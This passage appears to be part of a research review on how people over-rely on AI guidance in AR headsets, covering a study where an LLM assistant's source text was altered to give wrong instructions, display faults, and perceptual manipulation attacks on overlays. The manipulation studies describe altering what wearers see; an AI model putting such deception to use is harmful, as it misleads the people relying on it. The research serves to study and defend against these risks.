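The experiment would also have to be larger. Liu and colleagues had 96 wrong suggestions for each view, but reliably detecting a rise in acceptance from 25% to 35% would take about 330 for each, or more if some people accept nearly everything. Adding a group that sees the same map on a phone would show whether the headset itself makes a difference.

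### Knowing which way to go

The in-scene view had a clear advantage when participants had to locate their machine. After each choice, the display disappeared and they pointed to where the machine was. The median error rate was 8% with the map and zero with the in-scene view. This could matter in an emergency, because someone who picks the right exit on a wall map can still run the wrong way.

The map's pointing errors weren't enough to make the in-scene view better overall in this experiment. Even if every pointing error turned a good choice into a complete failure, the map's score with AI would fall only from 0.88 to about 0.81, still well above the in-scene view's 0.70. But participants stood still throughout. Someone walking with a map has to keep matching it to the corridors, and Liu and colleagues expect this to leave less attention for judging the options. They recommend letting people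 switch between the two displays, so that a wearer could choose an exit on the map and then follow the route in the scene.

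## What happens when a language-model assistant in a headset gives wrong instructions?

An assistant built on a language model can guide someone through a whole job and answer questions along the way, whereas an arrow or a glowing coffee machine offers advice on only one choice. The assistant can be wrong at any step. In *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) tested how people respond to wrong instructions from such an assistant in a headset. Participants followed 39% of them, although the correct manual was open in the same view.

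This is fairly close to how people might use AI glasses at work. But the experiment had only 18 participants, and none of them used the assistant on an ordinary screen, so it can't show whether the headset made them more willing to follow the assistant's instructions.

### A machine for mixing juice

The research took place at Know Center Research in Graz, Austria, on a laboratory rig that imitates an industrial machine, with six vessels, temperature and pH sensors, and a panel of pump switches. Participants wore a HoloLens 2 while mixing "juices" from plain and coloured water. The headset showed a page of the manual, a chat window and wireframe boxes around parts of the machine. When participants asked a question aloud, the assistant answered in speech and text, and the manual opened at the relevant page.

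Everyone did three tasks in the same order. The first was a simple recipe, the second included finding a faulty pump, and the third began with some of the equipment in the wrong place.

In the first study, in August and September 2025, the assistant's instructions were always right. Eighteen people had both the assistant and the manual, and another 18 had only the manual. In the second study, in December 2025 and January 2026, 18 new people had both the assistant and the manual. Rejc altered the text that the assistant drew on, so that the assistant was wrong in three of the 16 steps of the first task but right throughout the other two tasks. Participants learned about the errors only at the end of the session. The 2026 ACM Conference on Conversational User Interfaces (CUI) accepted a short paper on the second study, *An Investigation of Trust and Overreliance on Conversational Instructions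 in Augmented Reality*.

### Three wrong steps

| Step | Manual | Assistant | People who followed the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling the vessels | Red water in the smaller vessel, plain water in the larger | Red water in the smaller vessel, and only plain water in the smaller vessel | 8 of 18 |
| Fitting the sensors | Put the lid on, then insert the sensors | Insert the sensors, then put the lid on top | 7 of 18 |
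| Pumping the plain water | Use the switch for pump 4 | Use the switch for pump 3 | 6 of 18 |

(Rejc reports the first and last of these as 44% and 33%. The middle figure follows from the total.)

The filling instruction contradicts itself, so people could have spotted the problem without opening the manual. The pump instruction sounds sensible, and people could catch the error only by checking the manual or the machine. Yet two fewer people followed it. Participants may have become warier by then, but such a small difference could easily be chance.

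Eleven of the 18 participants (61%) followed at least one of the three wrong instructions. With so few people, the true share could be from about 39% to 80%. The 18 participants followed an average of 1.17 wrong instructions out of three, which gives the over-reliance rate of 39%.

Individuals differed widely from the average. Seven followed none of the wrong instructions, five followed one, two followed two and four followed all three. Those last four made 12 of the 21 mistakes. If everyone had shared the same 39% chance of following each wrong instruction, only about one person would have followed all three. Some people evidently relied on the assistant much more than others. Participants in Yazan and colleagues' study similarly differed in how often they checked a chatbot.

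Participants in the brick experiments followed wrong arrows much more often, but they had to check them from memory, while the people in Graz had the right answer in view. This fits the idea that people over-rely less on advice that is easy to check, though the tasks differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it. Someone who asks their glasses how to bleed a radiator won't usually have the manual open, so they might accept more wrong instructions than Rejc's participants did. They would also have more reason to be careful, since a mistake on the rig only spoiled coloured water.

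People who followed wrong instructions also did worse on the first task, completing 69% of the steps correctly compared with 94% for those who followed no wrong instructions. Following a wrong instruction presumably counts as getting that step wrong. The 11 people who did so followed an average of 1.9 wrong instructions each, which would account for about 12 of the 25 percentage points between the groups. They also scored 7 and 11 points lower on the two later tasks, when the assistant's instructions were correct, so they may have been less careful or found the machine harder to use, whatever the assistant told them.

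### Did trust lead people into the mistakes?

Participants rated six statements about their trust in the AI from 1 to 5, once before the tasks and again after each one.

| Average trust | Before | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed no wrong instructions (7 people) | 2.98 | 2.17 | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| Followed at least one (11 people) | 3.14 | 2.92 | 2.86 | 2.86 |

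Trust after the first task correlated with the number of wrong instructions people had followed (ρ = 0.59, where 1 means the rank orders match perfectly). In a regression with trust as the only predictor, each extra point of trust was associated with following 2.2 times as many wrong instructions. Rejc interprets this as evidence that people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its wrong instructions.

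But people gave these ratings after the mistakes. Someone who notices that the assistant has named the wrong pump will probably ignore the instruction and rate the assistant low, while someone who doesn't notice will follow the instruction and have no reason to rate it low. This would produce the same correlation even if trust had no influence on what people did.

The ratings from before the first task are a better test, and they hardly differed between the two groups (3.14 and 2.98). This suggests that noticing the errors lowered trust more than trust kept people from noticing them. But the groups were tiny, and people's answers to the six statements were not very consistent with one another at that point, so a modest effect of initial trust could have gone undetected.

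Trust fell by 0.81 points among people who followed no wrong instructions and by 0.22 among the others, but the difference between the groups' changes over time was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so it is uncertain whether trust really fell further in one group. The study does establish that trust changed over the session among participants as a whole.

A second questionnaire asked about trust in language models generally, with statements such as "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people". Those ratings barely changed, and they didn't predict who followed the wrong instructions. People seem to have lowered their opinion of this assistant without changing their opinion of the technology, which is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommend.

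### Why didn't trust recover?

Trust stayed low through the second and third tasks, although the assistant made no more errors. Rejc suggests that early experiences disproportionately influence later trust. This may be right, but the questionnaire makes recovery difficult to detect. One of its six statements is that the AI is very reliable and "I can count on it to be correct all the time". After a single error, that statement remains false even if 34 correct steps follow. Participants also couldn't know that the errors had stopped.

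Their lasting doubt doesn't appear to have done much harm. In the second task, the people who hadn't followed any wrong instructions looked at the chat window for 157 seconds on average, compared with 236 for the others, and still got more steps right. But they had a reliable manual to turn to, and a wearer with no alternative to the assistant might lose more by distrusting it.

Rejc also compared the two studies. After the first task, trust averaged 2.63 with the faulty assistant and 3.51 with the accurate one, a gap of 0.88 points. But the people in the second study had given lower ratings before they started (3.08 compared with 3.48), so nearly half of the gap was already there. The first study also asked about "the AR system with AI support", while the second asked about "the AI", so some people in the first study may have been rating the headset. The errors probably did reduce trust,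 but by closer to half a point than a whole point.

### Did people stop checking?

The headset recorded how long people looked at the manual and at the chat window. Rejc found that people with higher trust looked at the chat more and the manual less, and interprets this as a sign that they checked less. Both correlations are weak (about 0.3 in size). They also pool all three tasks, which counts each person three times and makes the results look more certain than they are. Neither correlation was significant within the first task, the only one with errors to catch.

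Time spent on the manual did not predict who followed the wrong instructions (ρ = −0.10). People who followed at least one wrong instruction looked at the manual for 333 seconds during the first task, slightly longer than the 289 seconds for those who followed none.

Comparing the two studies also suggests that people did check. The figures below are average viewing times in seconds for people who had both the assistant and the manual.

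| | Manual, accurate assistant | Manual, faulty assistant | Chat, accurate assistant | Chat, faulty assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 151 | 316 | 224 | 336 |
| Task 2 | 180 | 197 | 254 | 206 |
| Task 3 | 99 | 144 | 176 | 162 |

In the first task, people with the faulty assistant looked at the manual for twice as long as people with the accurate assistant. They may have spent some of that time confused rather than checking, and the two studies had different participants. Still, the difference suggests that people with the faulty assistant had not simply stopped looking at the evidence.

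Total viewing time is a crude measure, because someone could study the manual for five minutes and still not look at it in the few seconds after hearing "pump 3". A more informative measure would be whether people looked at the relevant page between each wrong instruction and their next action. The headset logged gaze to the millisecond, so it might be possible to check this in the existing recordings if they also include the time of each instruction.

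Rejc counted a mistake as over-reliance both when the person skipped the manual and when they compared the instruction with it but still followed the assistant. The thesis doesn't report how many of the 21 mistakes were of each kind. People who skipped the manual would need a reason to check it, while those who checked it and still made a mistake would need help noticing the discrepancy or deciding which source to believe.

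### Effort and trust when the assistant is right

In the first study, where the assistant made no planted errors, people who found the work more demanding trusted the system less. The correlations between NASA-TLX workload and trust ranged from −0.59 to −0.71 across the three tasks. For people who had only the manual, the correlations ranged from −0.33 to −0.57, and only the third task's was significant.

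With 18 people in each group, the data can't support Rejc's conclusion that workload and trust are much more closely linked when people have an AI assistant. A standard test of the difference between the two groups' correlations gives p-values between about 0.36 and 0.51, so the difference could easily be chance.

The direction of the link is also unclear. Hard work may make people think less of the assistant, or people who distrust the assistant may add to their own work by checking it. Someone struggling with an unfamiliar headset might also rate everything poorly. In the second study, people who avoided all the errors reported about as much workload as those who didn't (8.1 and 8.5 on a scale from 1 to 20), so there is no sign that catching the errors felt like harder work.

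The first study also found that people trusted an AI assistant in a headset about as much as an ordinary manual shown in the same way, which bears on whether people trust AI in headsets too much. Average trust after the first task was 3.51 with the assistant and 3.49 with only the manual.

### Was it the headset?

Some people seem to doubt AI less when its instructions appear in a headset. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of what systems such as ChatGPT write, but they didn't express similar doubts about the instructions overlaid on their task. They described the instructions as part of the physical task. The researchers suggest that the overlay seemed accurate because it fit closely with the surroundings, and that the simple interface, which showed no sources, may have added to this impression.

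That is the most direct support in this research for the worry about overlays, but it comes from interviews in which participants compared chatbots in general with one set of instructions they had just used. They may have trusted the instructions because they looked like a manual, which people expect someone to have checked, rather than because they saw them through a headset. Showing the same instructions on a tablet would help separate these explanations.

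Other recent experiments have varied the adviser instead of the display. In a 2026 experiment reported in *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*, de Souza Cardoso, Schwandt and colleagues put two human figures representing the same adviser in the wearer's view. One was a volumetric avatar, which is usually made from a 3D recording of a real person, and the other was a detailed 3D character. The figures gave step-by-step instructions and sometimes contradicted each other. Trust in the two did not detectably differ, and when they disagreed, people switched back and forth between them instead of sticking with one.

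People didn't favour either figure, which they might have done if realism made advice much more persuasive. But both figures were fairly lifelike, so the experiment provides little evidence about how either would compare with a line of text. De Souza Cardoso and colleagues also point out that people under time pressure may follow an instruction more because they are deciding quickly what to do next than because they trust whoever gave it. The same could be true in Graz, where the assistant and the manual disagreed and participants may just have acted on whichever they took in first.

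How an assistant combines speech and pictures also affects performance. Hong, Choi and Boh (2025), in *Demystifying Human Reliance on AI through a Dual-Coding Perspective*, ran two laboratory experiments in which people diagnosed problems with help from AI in an augmented-reality device. Instructions in a dominant tone improved efficiency when paired with schematic pictures, and effectiveness when paired with structural ones. A companion paper, *Empowering Human-AI Collaboration with AR* (2025), reports that inductive instructions (which go from particular cases to a general rule) sped up diagnosis with schematic pictures but slowed it with structural ones.

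Cognitive effort and confusion helped explain the effects in both papers. The reported outcomes cover how well people worked with help, but not whether they rejected bad help, even though the first paper has "reliance" in its title. A commanding voice that makes people work faster could plausibly also make them quicker to follow a wrong instruction, which would be worth testing.

*Evaluating the Use of Conversational Agents for Immersive Collaboration* compared a language-model agent with a live human collaborator in an immersive environment. People performed about as well with either and were about as satisfied, but with trade-offs in trust and enjoyment. Everyone was in the immersive environment, so the study did not test the effect of the display itself.

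The missing comparison would be simple to set up in Graz, with one group using the assistant and manual in the headset and another using both on a tablet beside the machine. Both groups would face the same three errors. Because mistakes were so concentrated in a few people, the experiment would need roughly 65 people per group to reliably detect a difference if one group followed 40% of the wrong instructions and the other followed 60%.

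Another group could see the errors on the machine itself. Rejc put them in the assistant's text and doesn't describe any box drawn around the wrong pump. The study is therefore mostly about incorrect text in a headset, and people might be more likely to follow a box around the wrong pump than a sentence about it.

### Glasses that only talk

Experiments that plant errors in the answers of consumer AI glasses are hard to find. In the closest study, *VisionClaw* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the errors occurred naturally. The study connected Meta's Ray-Ban glasses to an AI agent that could see through the camera, answer aloud and do tasks such as writing notes or filling a shopping basket. These glasses have no display, so there was no overlay.

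Twelve people did four tasks with each of three systems. One was VisionClaw. The second was an assistant in glasses that could see and talk, but people had to finish each task themselves on a phone. The third was a phone agent that could carry out tasks but had no visual input, so people had to describe things to it. People's ratings of trust and reliability did not differ significantly between the systems, but with so few people, this doesn't show that they trusted the systems equally.

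VisionClaw lowered mental demand and frustration, but it failed seven of its 48 tasks, compared with five for the phone agent and one for the glasses that couldn't act. The differences were not significant. Five of VisionClaw's failures came from one task, in which people asked it to make a note of what was on a printed receipt and it often misread the small print.

Those wrong notes could be used to test for over-reliance, but the study doesn't report whether people noticed the errors. One participant said "you will always have to double check", but this doesn't show that the participant did so. People who had to write the note themselves almost always got it right, perhaps because they had to read the receipt to copy it out.

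Four of the researchers also used VisionClaw in their daily lives, for an average of about 14 active days. They were happy to hand over minor jobs, but they didn't trust it to email important contacts or buy things unless they could check on a screen first. Liu, Lee and colleagues found that without a screen it was hard to tell whether a task was still running or had silently failed.

Unlike the people in Graz, someone with voice-only glasses has no overlay to distract them or give the advice false authority, but they also have no text to reread and no manual page beside it. To check what the assistant has done, they have to take out their phone, even though the main appeal of the glasses is that they don't need to.

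## Can wearers tell when an overlay is misplaced, delayed or manipulated?

The assistant in Graz gave wrong instructions because Rejc had altered the text it drew on. But an overlay can also mislead people when the AI is right, if the display puts the mark in the wrong place or shows it too late. Suppose an AI system correctly picks out the third valve in a row five metres away, but the headset misjudges the direction of the wearer's head by two degrees. The mark shifts by about 17 centimetres, which may put it on the fourth valve. An intruder who wanted the wearer to open the fourth valve could put a mark there too, and it would look the same to the wearer.

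In experiments, people readily lost trust in a faulty display, but they were poor at judging how much each fault affected their work. When researchers manipulated overlays, people mostly assumed they were seeing a glitch.

### Is it the AI or the display?

Reading the number on the valve would show that the mark is wrong, but not whether the AI or the display caused the error. A pattern of errors sometimes shows the cause, but a single mark on a single valve doesn't provide one. If every mark sits a little to the left of its object, the headset has probably misjudged where the head is pointing. If marks trail behind moving things and catch up when they stop, the data is arriving late.

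Wearers who blame the AI for the display's errors, or the display for the AI's, can end up trusting either one too much or too little. Suppose the AI picks the right object 95% of the time, and the display independently puts 90% of marks in the right place. Of 1,000 marks, 855 are then on the right object, ignoring rare cases where two errors cancel out. Of the other 145, 95 are wrong only because the display misplaced them, 45 only because the AI picked the wrong object, and 5 for both reasons.

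A wearer who blames the AI for all 145 wrong marks will think it is right about 86% of the time. They may reject its spoken advice, even though that advice doesn't depend on head tracking. If they blame the display for all of them, they will think the AI never makes mistakes, and may respond to a wrong mark by confidently choosing the object next to it.

A wearer may also miss a mark because the display is narrow or its image is faint, and conclude that the AI found nothing.

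### Six experiments on display faults

*Visual Factors Influencing Trust and Reliance with Augmented Reality Systems* (Bruder, Browne and colleagues, 2024) summarises six experiments at the University of Central Florida, each with 20 people. They tested six properties of head-worn displays: field of view, contrast, the accuracy and precision of head tracking, and network delays and dropouts. All six affected performance. Slight differences between displays often changed people's trust without changing their performance, and people tended to overestimate or underestimate how trustworthy the display was. The summary includes no figures, but two longer papers cover the tracking and network faults.

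In both papers, participants wore a see-through headset in a small room with a desert scene projected on all four walls. Groups of simulated people surrounded them, apparently ten metres away. One person in each group wore a red armband and the rest wore blue ones. The headset showed a red diamond above each person with a red armband, and participants had to turn all the way round and select all of these people as quickly and accurately as they could.

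The experimenters also told participants how much to rely on the diamonds. Depending on the trial, they had to:

- use only the diamonds and ignore the armbands
- look at the diamond first, then confirm with the armband
- look at the armband first, then confirm with the diamond
- use only the armbands and ignore the diamonds

The researchers fixed the wearers' strategy because trust is hard to measure directly or manipulate precisely. If people choose their own strategy, those who notice a fault may start checking armbands, and their errors then reflect both the fault and the change of strategy. Fixing the strategy separates the two effects, but the experiments then show only the errors that result from a given level of reliance, not how many wearers would choose it.

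In their summary, Bruder and colleagues report that performance improved more when people's trust matched the system's trustworthiness. This is hard to interpret because the experimenters had set how much people relied on the system. The result may only mean that some of the instructed strategies suited the quality of the display better than others.

### When a correct mark is in the wrong place

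Gottsacker, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the relationships between user behaviors and tracking factors on task performance*, analysed 18 people's results. The diamonds used to mark people were either offset sideways by one or two degrees or jittered within that range. Two degrees is about 35 centimetres at ten metres, and the people in each group sat side by side. The experimenters told participants that the diamonds always referred to the right person, so the study measures the effect of misplaced marks separately from the effect of wrong AI cues.

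When people used only the diamonds, an offset of two degrees led to significantly more errors than one degree or none. When they also looked at the armbands, the offset made no significant difference. Even with no added offset, people who used only the diamonds missed about one target in ten and selected about one wrong person for every ten targets. Each participant had adjusted the display beforehand until they could see no misalignment. Gottsacker and colleagues attribute these mistakes to error that remained in the display, which suggests that people can be misled by a misalignment they don't notice.

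### When a correct mark is late

*User Performance and Trust with Network-Connected Augmented Reality Head-Worn Displays* (Furuya, Gottsacker and colleagues, 2026) tested network faults with 20 participants. This time the simulated people walked back and forth in pairs. The diamonds either followed them with a delay of 0.75 or 1.5 seconds, or repeatedly froze and then caught up, with the freezes taking up 33% or 50% of the time.

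With the longer delay, participants who used only the diamonds wrongly selected an average of nearly four of the 20 people with blue armbands and missed nearly four of the 20 with red ones. Every other strategy led to an average of no more than about one mistake of each kind.

The table shows how each fault affected errors and speed, and how hard the task felt.

| Fault | Errors when using only the diamonds | Time taken | How hard the task felt |
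|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Rose at two degrees | No clear difference between levels | Harder at two degrees |
| Jitter | More wrong people selected at one degree, otherwise no clear change | No clear difference between levels | No significant difference |
| Delay | Rose | Rose with each step | No significant difference |
| Freezing | No significant change | Rose, then levelled off | Harder with each step |

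Delay made people slower and less accurate, but they didn't rate the task as significantly harder. When the overlay froze half the time instead of a third, people performed no worse but rated the task as harder. A frozen diamond above someone who is walking is obviously faulty, so people could wait for it to catch up. A delayed diamond keeps moving smoothly and looks as if it is working.

For all four faults, trust ratings fell with each increase in severity, including increases that did little or no further harm to performance. Someone wearing glasses with a patchy connection might therefore stop using marks that would still help them.

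These ratings don't show that people would notice the faults without being told. In the 2026 study, a label on each trial identified the level of delay or freezing, and participants rated all the levels together at the end, with pictures to remind them which was which. Because they rated "the AR system" as a whole, the results can't show whether a misplaced mark would make people doubt the AI behind it. An experiment could test this by mixing display faults with AI errors and asking people which kind they had just seen.

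Checking the armbands was also unusually easy. On average, none of the strategies was significantly faster than doing the task without diamonds. Someone who needs an overlay because of smoke or darkness has no armband to check and may have to rely on the diamonds alone.

### When someone changes the overlay on purpose

*Exploring User Reactions and Mental Models Towards Perceptual Manipulation Attacks* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 21 people had to click a mouse as soon as a red box on a monitor turned green. When the headset showed a false green box over the red one, 15 of the 21 clicked. Without false boxes, nobody had clicked early in 168 attempts. The false box was partly transparent and slightly misaligned, so people could still see the real one.

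Part of this was confusion about the instructions. One participant wondered whether to respond to green on the screen or to any green. But the false boxes also slowed people on attempts in which nothing false appeared. During the part of the session that included false boxes, people were unusually slow in 33 of 84 such attempts, compared with 10 of 168 attempts earlier. A wearer who has seen a few false marks may hesitate over real signals too.

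Of the 20 people whose interviews were available, 14 at first thought the manipulations were glitches, and some thought the headset was trying to help them. Ten guessed that the strange content was a deliberate part of the study.

The harm from misleading content was less clear in Anspach (2025), *The Impact of Manipulative Content on Human Performance in Augmented Reality*, a Colorado State University thesis. The analysis covers 16 people who wore a HoloLens 2 while playing a memory game with real cards, turning over two at a time to find pairs. After they first turned a card over, a label stayed beside it for the rest of the round. Depending on the round, the labels named the right card, named the wrong card, gave facts about platypuses or mixed all three. One round had no labels.

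People needed an average of 13.4 guesses with correct labels, 17.3 with no labels and 19.3 with misleading ones. Anspach concludes that misleading labels impair performance, but the difference was significant only when they were compared with correct labels, not with no labels. The platypus facts did the clearest harm, raising the average time from 91 seconds to 134.

The game made false labels fairly easy to catch, because people saw the face of each card as they turned it over. Some players ignored the labels once they realised the labels were false. Others used them to keep track of which cards they had already seen. Still, some described even incorrect or irrelevant labels as "hints". Anspach measured trust only through short interviews, so the thesis can't show how much the false labels reduced it.

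A demonstration at Duke University suggests that people may not notice when a headset alters the scene in front of them. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025), in *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality*, had people drive a toy car through a miniature city while wearing a Meta Quest 3, which altered some of the signs. In a pilot test, two of three users didn't notice that the names on the buildings had changed, and drove to the hospital when asked to go to the hotel. heise's *Researchers warn of visual attacks in Augmented Reality* presents this as showing "how easily people can be deceived", but three people are far too few to establish that. The researchers planned a full study.

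Software may catch some manipulations that people miss. According to heise, an earlier system by the same researchers detected almost 89% of the manipulations in a test dataset. That figure doesn't show how often the system would raise false alarms.

### Noticing is not always enough

*Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether people recognise false content. The researchers told 26 participants that they would be evaluating assistance apps on an Apple Vision Pro. While participants did everyday tasks, the headset added virtual objects or changed how real ones looked.

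Twenty-two participants mistook a virtual toy block for a real one at least once. The same number gave up on throwing away some paper because virtual flowers made the bin look like a flowerpot. Eleven participants realized the flowers were virtual but assumed the whole pot was too, and never considered that a real object might be underneath.

In the walking task, 23 people went round at least one virtual obstacle, although only three believed an obstacle was real. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting false content doesn't prevent people from complying with it. But walking round an obstacle takes little effort, and it was a sensible precaution because, as some participants worried, the obstacle might have been hiding something real. The result is therefore weak evidence that people would follow a cue they knew to be false if doing so were difficult or dangerous.

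The results of the shopping task are more troubling. Participants chose between identical products on which the headset had drawn different logos, patterns or slogans. For each type of product, the researchers judged that the virtual designs had influenced 22 or 23 of the 26 participants, many of whom knew that the designs weren't real. But the purchases were hypothetical, and the task had no comparison condition without manipulation.

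According to the paper's abstract, the most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect, but the results don't clearly support this. All 26 people touched at least one virtual block, but participants rated that scenario as less plausible than the obstacle scenario. The obstacles were among the more effective manipulations, yet most people recognised them as virtual.

No participant at first attributed the strange events to an attacker. They suggested software bugs, features of the experiment or advertising. The cover story may have encouraged these explanations, and participants had little reason to expect an attack in a university laboratory.

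People warned about attacks may still not notice them. In *Just stop doing everything for now!*, Sajid, Bukhari and colleagues (2025) told 20 people about common security attacks, then interfered with the virtual pieces while they solved a puzzle in headsets. Average workload was 14.2 out of 30 without interference and 14.7 or 14.0 with it, depending on the type of interference, so a workload questionnaire would not have revealed the attacks. In an earlier pilot with a time limit and no warning, participants were too busy trying to finish to notice the attacks.

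### Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Whoever controls an overlay can influence a wearer who doesn't check it. That could be an intruder, but also the app's maker, an employer or an advertiser. An advertiser may not need to deceive anyone if people respond to virtual designs they know aren't real.

Documented cases of someone deliberately manipulating a headset wearer's view outside a laboratory are hard to find. Cheng and colleagues wrote that they were studying such attacks before they appeared in practice. The closest real-world harms they describe are accidental injuries and deaths linked to applications such as Pokémon Go, a phone game that places virtual creatures in real surroundings. Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled an app, and didn't test the whole route from breaking in to changing what the wearer sees.

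The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because few people have worn glasses that can place virtual objects convincingly in the world. Attacks may also go unreported if victims respond as the participants did. Someone who misses a turn because of a false arrow would probably blame the app, and their complaint would look much like one about poor head tracking or a slow connection.

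## Which designs help people reject wrong advice?

A design that gets people to check arrows could help whether the AI, the display or an attacker made the arrow wrong, because following it leads to the same mistake. Researchers have tried two main approaches, nearly always on ordinary screens. One is to make people think before they accept advice. This takes time, and it has reduced over-reliance in some experiments but increased it in at least one. The other is to make the advice easier to check, which looks more promising for headsets but works only if the wearer can see the evidence.

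### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and planned pauses to interrupt snap judgements, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied it to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI system identified the right ingredient to remove.

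In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. Three forcing designs gave the same suggestion and explanation, but people had to do one of the following:

- click a button to see the suggestion
- choose for themselves first, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change their answer
- wait 30 seconds while the system appeared to process the image

The table shows how people did on the first part of the task, choosing which ingredient to remove.

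| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the AI was right, people's accuracy was about 72% with the ordinary designs and 67% with the forcing designs. Forcing therefore seems to have made people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice.

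People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but they didn't find the task any harder. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show which is best. People who enjoy demanding thinking seem to have benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs raised their rate of fully correct replacements from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change.

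Forcing designs don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking.

### Making the advice easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people over-rely partly because checking doesn't seem worth the effort. A simple calculation shows why it might not be. Suppose the advice is right with probability *r*, a check takes *c* seconds and catches a share *d* of the errors, and following wrong advice wastes *L* seconds. Checking saves time on average if

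(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If an arrow is right 95% of the time, a three-second check catches 80% of errors, and a wrong turn wastes a minute, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 60 = 2.4 seconds, so it isn't worth the three seconds it takes. If a wrong turn wastes ten minutes, checking saves an average of 24 seconds and is clearly worth it. Designers can encourage checking by making checks quicker or more likely to catch errors, or by making the stakes more obvious.

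Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to pick the real exit from four options, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time gave them suggestions. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, that route went through a wall.

The highlighted route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares across, but not in small or medium ones. In a small maze, people could find the exit about as easily without the highlighting. Directions written beside the maze ("left, up, right") contained the same information, but they reduced over-reliance no more than a suggestion alone did. In another experiment, people over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

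People over-relied less when the AI's reasoning appeared on the thing they had to check than when it came as written directions, which is encouraging for overlays. But the line helped because it let people see the error. An arrow to the wrong valve shows only the AI's conclusion, so the wearer has nothing comparable to check unless the valve is numbered.

In a version where the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 participants followed wrong advice. This shows that people reject advice when they can plainly see it is wrong. Designers can't use this as a remedy, because a real system that could detect that the line crossed a wall would not have suggested that exit.

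### Does it help to decide first?

Asking people to decide before they see the advice is a common form of cognitive forcing, but studies of it have had conflicting results. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) had 298 people read the records of 15 university students and predict whether each would graduate or drop out. About half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the rest saw it after making their own. The AI was wrong about four of the students.

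In a study by Spillner and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's prediction significantly increased over-reliance, raising the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58%. They understate this in their abstract, writing that they found "no evidence" that deciding first reduces over-reliance. Deciding first also lengthened the whole study from an average of 13.8 minutes to 16.4.

Earlier studies had been more favourable to having people decide before seeing the AI's advice. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes Ben Green and Yiling Chen's large 2019 study of ethical decisions, in which deciding first improved people's performance with AI. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less often if they had decided first. Deciding first was also one of Buçinca and colleagues' three forcing designs.

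Only the meal and student experiments measured over-reliance directly. Spillner and colleagues point out that performance can improve because people accept more advice from an AI that is better than they are. The radiologists' lower agreement could mean that they rejected more wrong advice, more right advice or both.

Those two tasks also differed in how many options people had. People choosing an ingredient had about ten, so they would seldom make the same mistake as the AI by chance. People predicting whether a student would graduate had only two, so if they and the AI were both wrong, they had given the same answer. Seeing the AI agree may have made a wrong first answer feel confirmed. Spillner and colleagues suggest instead that people who had already put effort into a decision were more open to the AI's view. Neither explanation has much evidence yet.

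The meal experiment compared forcing with advice that came with an explanation, and explanations can themselves increase over-reliance. Spillner and colleagues tested having people decide before seeing the advice, with and without explanations, and over-reliance rose in both cases. But all their evidence about wrong advice comes from the same four student records, and participants had nothing at stake and got no feedback until the end. Deciding first may still help experts, or people choosing among many options, but it is not a safe default.

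### Questions, counter-arguments and pauses

Other designs try to make people think after they see the advice. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) tested six of them on 108 people choosing meals for someone with diabetes. Each person answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's suggestion, and then with one of the six designs added.

When the AI was wrong, people who had been right on their own gave up their answer 46% of the time. That is about as often as people who had been wrong switched to the AI's answer when it was right (42%).

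Reliance improved significantly when the AI asked questions about its suggestion or showed its confidence, but not with written explanations or when people had to enter their own confidence. However, each design had only 18 users, and a significant result for one design but not another doesn't establish that the first is better. Chen and colleagues also contradict themselves about the questions. They write later that the questions reduced "reliance calibration", and suggest in the abstract that the questions may have lowered performance. People found the questions less easy and less useful than written explanations.

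Questions may help partly by exposing the AI's mistakes. One participant noticed that the AI had identified pizza on a plate that plainly had none, and wanted to choose the other plate. Seeing a line go through a maze wall exposes a mistake in a similar way.

Breaking a decision into steps can also expose mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked complicated factual claims, in some cases one part at a time. The steps helped when the AI's advice was misleading, but they didn't improve performance overall and could make people reject good advice. Asking people to reflect on each document's usefulness made the results worse, probably because it took too much mental work.

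Extra thinking takes effort, so it makes sense to ask for it only when people need it. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) adapted an AI assistant to how much the user trusted it at that moment. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. After each answer, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

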